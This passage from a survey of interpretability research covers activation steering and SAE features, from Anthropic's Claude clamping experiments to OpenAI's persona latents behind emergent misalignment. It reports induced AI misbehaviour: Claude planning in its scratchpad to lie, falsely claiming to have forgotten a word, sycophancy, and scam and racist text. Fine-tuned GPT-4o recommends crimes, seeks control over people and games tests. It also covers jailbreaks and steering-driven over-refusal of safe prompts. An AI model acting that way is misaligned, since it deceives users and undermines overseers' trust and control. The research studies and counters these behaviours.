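Other features correspond to ways of treating the user rather than to a topic like a bridge, which makes them more like character traits. One feature, for sycophantic praise, is strongly active on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". Templeton and colleagues tested it with a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally corrected the mistake, but with the feature set to 5 times its maximum, it praised the user extravagantly instead. The change affected whether Claude accepted a false claim as well as how warmly it wrote. Anthropic adds that the feature's presence means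 only that Claude could be sycophantic.

Another feature responds to sarcastic praise, such as a remark that someone's brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. Templeton and colleagues describe no clamping result for this feature, so their examples don't show whether turning it up would make Claude sarcastic.

Anthropic's researchers clamped a feature for secrecy and discretion to 5 times its maximum activation. Claude had a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before answering. With the feature turned up, it used the scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

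Clamping could also make an answer more truthful. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although it can't erase part of a conversation it is still processing. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Two features with quite different labels corrected the same falsehood, so the result is only weak evidence for either label.

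Some trained behaviour persisted even under extreme clamping. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested a kind of internal conflict. Mowshowitz thought it made sense given Sonnet's fine-tuning. In another test, clamping a feature for scam emails led Claude to write a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

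The researchers also asked Claude a set of questions about itself and looked for features that were active for these questions but not for a similar question about the weather. These features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. One feature's label, which Mowshowitz reproduces, describes characters who discover that they are fictional and break the fourth wall.

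Templeton and colleagues infer that Claude's representation of its "AI assistant" persona draws on familiar ideas about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They warn against reading the features literally, since a feature for emotions might be active because Claude is telling the user that it has none. They report no clamping experiments on these features and say it remains unclear how the model uses them.

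The researchers clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants that was active across a wide range of conversations with Claude. At −2 times its maximum, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered in a more human-like way. The researchers speculate that the feature plays an important part in representing that persona. Clamping it to a negative value goes further than switching it off. It pushes the model into a state that the SAE would not record in normal use, because the encoder never produces a strength below zero.

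In 2024, these features were one part of a long survey that also covered cities, immunology and computer code. Anthropic later treated features like these as evidence about personas.

### Searching for a feature instead of writing contrast pairs

Training an SAE doesn't require naming a behaviour in advance, but someone still has to find a useful feature among millions. Templeton and colleagues usually searched by giving Claude a text about a concept and listing the most active features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included the bridge feature, a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Often the most active features had more to do with punctuation or grammar than with the concept. The researchers therefore looked for features that were active on several relevant texts and inactive on others chosen for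 contrast, which involved much of the same work as writing contrast pairs.

The researchers also compared feature clamping with steering vectors in seven cases where clamping had worked and one or two positive and negative examples had been enough to find the feature. They computed each steering vector from the same examples, subtracting the average activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones, then adjusted its strength by hand.

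The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which concerned secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the feature steered the model usefully.

The comparison favoured features in two ways. The researchers included only cases in which a feature had already worked, so they could not have found a case where the vector succeeded and the feature failed. They also built the vectors from only one or two examples of each kind, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had averaged over hundreds of pairs. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, with more examples, vectors might work as well as features or better. They think features are mainly useful for uncovering concepts that a researcher may not have thought to specify.

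"Scaling Monosemanticity" presents its steering experiments as an extension of earlier work on activation steering and points to two differences. Its directions came from an unsupervised method, and Sonnet was much larger than the models in most earlier experiments.

### When a feature's label is wrong

Anyone who clamps a feature relies on its label, which usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly. Most activations are much weaker, and Templeton and colleagues found that features became less specific as their activation weakened. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature to instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together. Some readers objected that such a label may therefore misdescribe what a feature usually responds to.

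Templeton and colleagues reply that weak activity may reflect low confidence that the concept is present, a looser connection to it, or noise from an imperfect SAE. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and had seen that setting them to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. The strongest activations also have the most influence on what the model writes.

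These replies support using a feature's label to predict the effect of turning up the feature. They are less useful for monitoring a model, which requires deciding what a weak activation means. Clamping can't settle that either, because a test at 10 times a feature's maximum activation gives little evidence of what the feature means at a tenth of that maximum.

Ronge and colleagues found a more basic problem, which was that labels were wrong even for strong activations. They repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

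The basic method worked on a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. Someone who suppressed it only in sentences about drinks would probably have seen coffee disappear and concluded that the label was right. Similarly, a feature for "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards was active on text about exposure in photography.

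Labels also described the differences between features poorly. Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels, and for each one the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own terms more strongly than the other four did, but only two of the five did. Across the whole model, three features shared the label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects when clamped.

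Some of this may not apply to Claude. The largest dictionary for Sonnet had about a thousand times as many features as each of those for Llama, and a different model wrote its labels. The "coff" feature came from layer 29 of 32, close to where the model outputs its next token, so a feature for a word fragment is less surprising there than in the middle layers. But the Morocco and exposure features came from layer 18, near the middle. Ronge and colleagues present a few examples, not a random sample, so their results show that labels can fail but not how often.

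### Cherry-picking and its critics

The clamping results have a similar sampling problem. Templeton and colleagues mostly illustrate each feature with one or a few exchanges, and don't report how many features they clamped without success. A single exchange can show that changing a feature can change an answer, but estimating how reliably it does so would take many prompts, a score for each answer, and a check on whether the model had become worse at other things.

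Sixteen days before the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about it, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Casper gave a 95% chance that Anthropic would turn hand-picked features up or down, and a 25% chance that it would use an SAE to find and fix a harmful behaviour. Of the ten outcomes, only the three he considered likely happened. His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes, so by his own measure the paper fell slightly short of his expectations.

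In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) calls the experiments brilliant but complains that Anthropic kept producing selected examples without showing that SAEs do any practical job better than existing tools. He began to worry that the research might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

Mowshowitz thought this standard unreasonable, since Anthropic was asking whether the method worked on a large model at all. One of the paper's authors told him that the examples weren't cherry-picked, and he pointed out that Anthropic had published 3,000 randomly chosen features. Anyone can look at the texts on which those features are active, which helps in judging their labels, but the texts don't show what happens when someone clamps a typical feature. A commenter on Casper's post argued that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests on other models but couldn't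 repeat the scaling experiment.

The argument was partly about how new the work was. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he said Sonnet was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer and some of the features were imaginative and abstract, but he called this a difference in degree, not in kind. John Pressman, a commentator, objected to critics who dismissed the work as steering vectors with extra steps. He argued that a steering vector starts with a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE gives some evidence of the concepts the model has learned for itself.

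Nanda's point fits the arithmetic, since clamping is computed in nearly the same way as earlier steering. Pressman's point is about where the directions come from, and Anthropic had been developing its own way of finding them through its research on SAEs. So if Anthropic borrowed anything here, it was the practice of adding a direction to change behaviour.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the May experiments as qualitative, then presents a case study of social bias.

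## Side effects, and steering compared with prompting

For that case study, Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all from the largest SAE and related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers set each feature at nine steering factors from −20 to 20, a range they call arbitrary, and gave every steered version the same multiple-choice tests. MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, measured knowledge. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and a set of opinion questions covered abortion and immigration.

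### A safe range with side effects inside it

Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly steady at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared this "sweet spot". If the factors are multiples of a feature's highest recorded strength, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the setting of 10 at which Claude claimed to be a bridge was well outside the range.

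Steering inside the range still changed many answers. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Other changes, which Anthropic calls off-target effects, were harder to predict from the features' labels. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

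Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the topics that activate it, and that turning it up may not change answers in the way the label suggests.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, although the overall score fell by only about 3%. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, while the other left it unchanged. The researchers noticed these two among the 29 features after running the tests, so the result needs repeating on new questions.

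Anthropic also tried using prompts to change the answers about abortion and immigration. In these limited experiments, prompting was about as effective as steering and had comparable off-target effects. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

Off-target effects are common in open models too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour. They then steered at strengths that didn't garble the text and had another language model score every answer for all 67 behaviours.

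Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions produced only 0.007 points. Much of the variation came from one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser.

Where two behaviours each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the similarity between two vectors, but this can't work for such a pair because the similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict which vectors would increase refusal. Ong and colleagues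 did better by estimating how a vector's effect would pass through later layers. Before steering the model, they correctly predicted an increase or a decrease for 68–78% of the side effects their method flagged.

### More refusals and lower test scores in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse more unsafe requests without further training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these in turn, tested the effect on 250 prompts from the WildGuard safety benchmark, and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

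They compared two clamping values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal columns in the table use WildGuard prompts, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
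| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher value, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but also about two-thirds of the safe ones. Its maths score fell by more than half, and its MMLU score came within 11 points of the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals don't explain these losses, because the model never refused a benchmark question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features involved in refusal may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had assumed.

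The system prompt left the accuracy scores almost unchanged. It also worked slightly better than clamping the feature against Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Averaged over five topics, the attack succeeded 55.9% of the time against the ordinary model, 32.6% with the feature clamped at 12 and 29.4% with the system prompt.

The prompt also had side effects. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the prompted model refused 55.2% of the safe questions, while the steered model refused 45.6% at the higher clamping value. The prompt raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts much less than steering did, but O'Brien and colleagues had used WildGuard to choose the feature, which may have biased that comparison in favor of steering.

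### AxBench

A fair comparison needs many concepts and the same test for every method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts from the labels of public SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It steered the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat models to work each concept into their answers while they followed ordinary instructions.

A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

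score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets a combined score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the combined score is also zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning bridges but ignores the question gets zero.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues gave the methods that needed training examples 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. For each steering method, they chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also used AUROC to measure how well each method detected a concept in a text. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

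The table shows averages over two layers in each model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is a learned steering vector that Wu and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Steering score, 0–2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
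| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scored no higher than 0.633 on either. Even prompting averaged less than half the maximum score.

The vectors computed by subtraction beat the labelled SAE features in 58.7% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. This fits Templeton and colleagues' caveat that the features' advantage might disappear if the vectors were computed from more examples.

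The last column again shows that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that the SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words rather than ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post by topic. For example, if a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label.

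With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag and tuned the strength separately for each. Their result shows that well-chosen features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that most features can.

### The Eiffel Tower on an open model

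AxBench's low scores are hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude's obvious obsession. A reproduction published in November 2025 helps explain the difference. Its developer tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, using an SAE feature from layer 15 of 32 and AxBench's three criteria.

Steering worked best at about twice the feature's highest recorded value. At much higher strengths, the model produced strings such as "E E E E". Anthropic, however, had often steered Claude at 5 or 10 times the maximum. The developer couldn't explain why Claude tolerated more, but suggested that Claude's size or Anthropic's careful choice of feature might be the cause.

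At the best strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score averaged 0.44 over 400 instructions, compared with 1.67 for the same model unsteered but given a system prompt to refer to the tower in every answer.

If every answer had earned those three averages, the combined score would have been about 1.0. It was less than half that because the answers were uneven. An answer scores zero if it is fluent but doesn't mention the tower, or if it mentions the tower and then collapses into repetition. People who chatted with Golden Gate Claude saw a few memorable answers and had no reason to average in the failures.

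The developer improved the results somewhat. Clamping the feature brought the tower into more answers than adding a constant amount did, without worsening the other scores. AxBench, however, had found clamping less effective on Gemma. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight tower features at once, in four layers, helped only slightly.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

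The open models in these comparisons are small, and prompting may have done better partly because the tasks suit chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Alex Turner, first author on the Activation Addition paper, and Mark Kurzeja had tried to make its commercial Gemini 1.5 models more truthful.

They learned their vectors with bi-directional preference optimisation (BiDPO), which Cao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Each training example was a question with a correct and an incorrect answer. Training adjusted the vector so that adding it favoured the correct answer and subtracting it favoured the incorrect one.

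On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a steering vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy on other questions from the benchmark by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 examples in the prompt raised it by only about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA raised it by 17.8 points. Another team at the company tried steering for its own purposes and strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

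These results reversed with the second version of Gemini 1.5. The vector now raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with 256 examples reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The other team now strongly preferred the system prompt. The vector's gain was about as large as before, but the baseline had changed because the new models were much better at learning from examples in a prompt.

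Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative. They also lost confidence in the early gains. On HaluEval, a benchmark for recognising made-up answers, an apparent improvement came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. They came to regard the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA as a poor test, since a vector might only teach the model to spot simple patterns in the options. When the second version answered in its own words, steering made its answers slightly worse.

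Another Google DeepMind team was losing confidence in SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The detectors only read the model's features and did not steer it.

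An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

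The SAEs did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could help in similar ways.

Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research. They said their own results alone would not have justified this, but AxBench and other studies had also found that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods. They kept SAEs as one of their tools and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

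### Newer methods and broader tests

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) narrowed the gap between steering and prompting in *Steer Like the LLM*. They treated a prompt as a kind of steering and found that it changed a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They therefore trained a method called PSR to imitate the prompt by choosing a steering strength for each token. They report that PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and in steering personas.

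In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including PSR, on the two Gemma 2 models used in AxBench. They measured how strongly each method made the model express the intended concept, then checked for damage to fluency, knowledge, maths, refusal, social bias and truthfulness. They tested methods with adjustable strength at a range of settings.

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method also caused more side effects overall. One form of PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Steering could still express the concept more strongly than prompting could. Methods that learned their vectors generally offered a better trade-off than those that computed them by subtraction.

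PSR can do well on AxBench and still trail prompting in this test because AxBench tests whether an answer is fluent and follows the instruction, but not whether steering has made the model worse at maths or more biased. Yang and colleagues also had to decide how to combine many kinds of damage into one measure, and a developer who cared only about refusal might rank the methods differently.

The ranking also depends on the layer and the task. In AxBench, the vectors computed by subtraction scored 0.322 at layer 20 of the larger model but only 0.158 at layer 31. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting was stronger overall, but steering could match or beat it when the target was broad. A vector for a general trait can do well on such a test even if a vector for one narrow form of it would not. Steering with a learned vector did best on personality, with a combined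 score of about 2.43, compared with 2.25 for language features such as style. Prompting scored around 3.0 overall.

These comparisons explain why CAA could beat a system prompt on some behaviours in Llama 2, while prompting changed a larger model's behaviour more effectively than any steering method. They give developers little reason to use steering for a change they can get by prompting. However, most of the evidence comes from two small Gemma models, and the Gemini project shows how quickly a new model version can change the ranking of methods.

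### Steering as a test of causes

Researchers may also steer a model to test whether a particular feature affects its output. If a prompt asks for baseball and the model writes about baseball, this shows that the model can follow the request, but not whether the feature contributed. Changing the feature while keeping the prompt the same tests that directly.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as a form of controlled damage, which makes it less useful in a product. They defend it as a test because they think it can confirm that a feature's label reflects more than a quirk of the texts used to choose it. In their experiments, features selected only because their activity matched a tag often steered the model towards that topic. Such a test can also reveal unwelcome effects. Turning up Anthropic's gender bias feature increased the bias score, which its label didn't indicate would happen.

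O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature mediates a behaviour if changing the feature reliably changes the behaviour, but that the feature may have other roles and other features may produce the same behaviour. A random direction of similar strength is a useful control for this test.

Even with that control, steering may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Anthropic calls such states "ungrammatical" and suggests gentler interventions, such as rescaling only the features that are already active. Side effects also make the result harder to interpret. If a vector for honesty also makes answers longer, a researcher has to check whether the extra length caused the improvement.

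This use of steering depends on having a good hypothesis about which feature to change. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs could help researchers form one when a model behaved in a way nobody understood. They also planned to explore model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training to find what changed.

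## OpenAI's persona features, found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI used model diffing in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect earlier that year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

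How often the misalignment appears depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### Training GPT-4o on bad advice

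Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first tested whether other kinds of bad training data had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. It then wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure or insecure code.

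They tested each copy on 44 open-ended prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the misalignment score is the percentage graded 4 or 5. Malice meant an intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts, but a wish for more power didn't count by itself. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with newly generated ones.

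After the model was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, its first suggestion for making money was to rob a bank. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Insecure code had a smaller effect than either, which the researchers attribute to how they generated the data.

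A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted similarly. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The result was again broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

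### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To look for it, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. The SAE had 2.1 million features, which OpenAI calls latents. It kept the 64 strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, rather than penalising the total strength of the latents.

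The researchers ran this SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each latent i,

Δᵢ = (average strength after) − (average strength before)

The averages cover the tokens of all 44 test prompts, excluding the system prompt. The researchers then averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest increase.

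To find out which latents affected the answers, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They added the latent's direction at every token, citing Turner and colleagues, among others, for the technique. They first used a vector 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. They then compared these latents, each at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and chose the ten that produced the most misalignment.

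The researchers used the same 44 prompts to choose the latents and their strengths and to measure the results, so the figures for GPT-4o probably overstate the effects somewhat. This matters less for the reverse test, in which they subtracted the directions from the fine-tuned models.

### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the largest effect. When the researchers added its direction to the original GPT-4o and offered to grant it a wish, the model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a post published with the paper, this almost completely removed the misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The post calls steering a "blunt instrument"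 because some steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly.

The paper calls #10 the "toxic persona" latent, and the post calls it the "misaligned persona". On web text, it was most active on quotations from characters the context showed to be morally dubious, such as a German fighter pilot joking about shooting up a crowd. In real chats, it was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks.

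Wang and colleagues then tested whether the latent responded to jailbreaks in general or to those that give the model a character to play. Some jailbreaks describe a character with no rules, while in others the user might claim to need harmful information for historical research. The latent's peak activation separated the character jailbreaks from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is better evidence for a persona, because both groups of jailbreaks are meant to get past the model's rules, but only one gives it a character to play.

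Of the other nine latents, six relate at least loosely to sarcasm and three to fiction or first-person narration. Latent #89 was most active on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 on reports of sarcastic speech, and #55 on sarcasm from fictional characters. The researchers call these three "sarcastic persona" latents because, in chats, they were most active on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant.

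Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with #31 made it less accurate. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers and had higher #55 activation than models trained on subtly wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single latent, so #10 alone doesn't account for emergent misalignment.

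The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. Because a malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, strengthening it helps the model predict the bad examples, but it also brings out the character's other behaviors. As evidence, they found that adding #10's direction to the original model lowered its training loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice could therefore reduce the loss by strengthening this direction. The researchers say it is still unclear how fine-tuning does this.

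OpenAI also found evidence in the chain of thought of o3-mini, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Before it was rewarded for bad advice, o3-mini often referred there to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or a "bad boy persona", and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. Talk of characters therefore accompanies the misalignment, but the characters may not cause the model's answers. The SAE also came from a different model, so the experiment doesn't connect these passages to latent #10.

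### Early warning and re-alignment

Latent #10 separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. To find out how much bad data it takes to misalign a model, the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad data of either kind, latent #10 was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

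OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-4o models on code that cheated by tampering with tests instead of solving the problem. These models scored zero on the 44 prompts, but did worse than a control on separate tests of deception and sabotage. Latent #10 gave a similar signal, as it was more active in them than in models trained on honest solutions.

However, latent #10 isn't strongly active in every misaligned model. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some versions became both misaligned and incoherent, but the latent showed little activity. The researchers think this is probably a different effect.

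The researchers also tried a more realistic search that didn't use the 44 prompts. When they ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning examples, latent #10 came 58th and the three sarcastic persona latents were in the top 100. A developer could have found all four by reading the labels of a hundred latents, but would still have needed some idea of the bad behaviour to test whether they caused it.

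Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, and another model could easily detect it. They also compared models separated by a short, narrow fine-tuning run. Ordinary post-training is longer and broader, and might change the model's representations so much that an SAE trained beforehand no longer fits them.

OpenAI reports that training the insecure-code model on secure code for only 30 steps, or 120 examples, reduced its misalignment score to zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5% after 35 steps. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, and latent #10 didn't return to its original level. Training in an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing what the model learned from the bad code.

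### The latent that fell most

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Latent #−1 had the largest decrease, and steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The other latents that reduced misalignment all increased incoherence.

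Restoring many of these latents made a misaligned model behave better, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o did little to misalign it. Steering with the toxic and sarcastic latents could both misalign the original model and make a misaligned one behave better. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona latents as drivers of misalignment and the others as protection against it.

OpenAI calls #−1 the "assistant persona" latent. In chats, it was most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it was stronger than any other latent. When the model answered the same questions as either an assistant or a user, #−1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active for the assistant. Adding it made answers clear and practical, and subtracting it made them abstract and whimsical.

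On web text, the latent was most active on instructions and consumer advice, which reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's default tone. Such a latent would have helped the base model predict explanatory prose, and post-training may then have made it part of the Assistant persona. The experiments show that restoring it has a strong effect, but they don't distinguish the assistant's character from its usual way of explaining things.

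### Finding causes with attribution

Both studies ranked latents by how much their activity changed. This approach can miss a latent that changes little but has a large effect, and it requires two closely related models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a method that needs only one model. They had the model answer the same prompt several times and compared a good answer with a bad one.

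For each answer, they estimated how much each latent had contributed to making that answer likely. At a given token of the prompt, the estimate is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The dot is the same calculation as in a projection. The gradient g shows how the loss on the answer would change if the activation changed slightly. The loss rises as the answer becomes less likely.

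Suppose an activation lies 2 units further along a latent's direction than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5. Then g · d is −0.5 and δ is −(−0.5) × 2 = 1. Resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1, making the answer about 2.7 times less likely. If the latent were already at its average, δ would be zero, no matter how sensitive the answer was to that direction.

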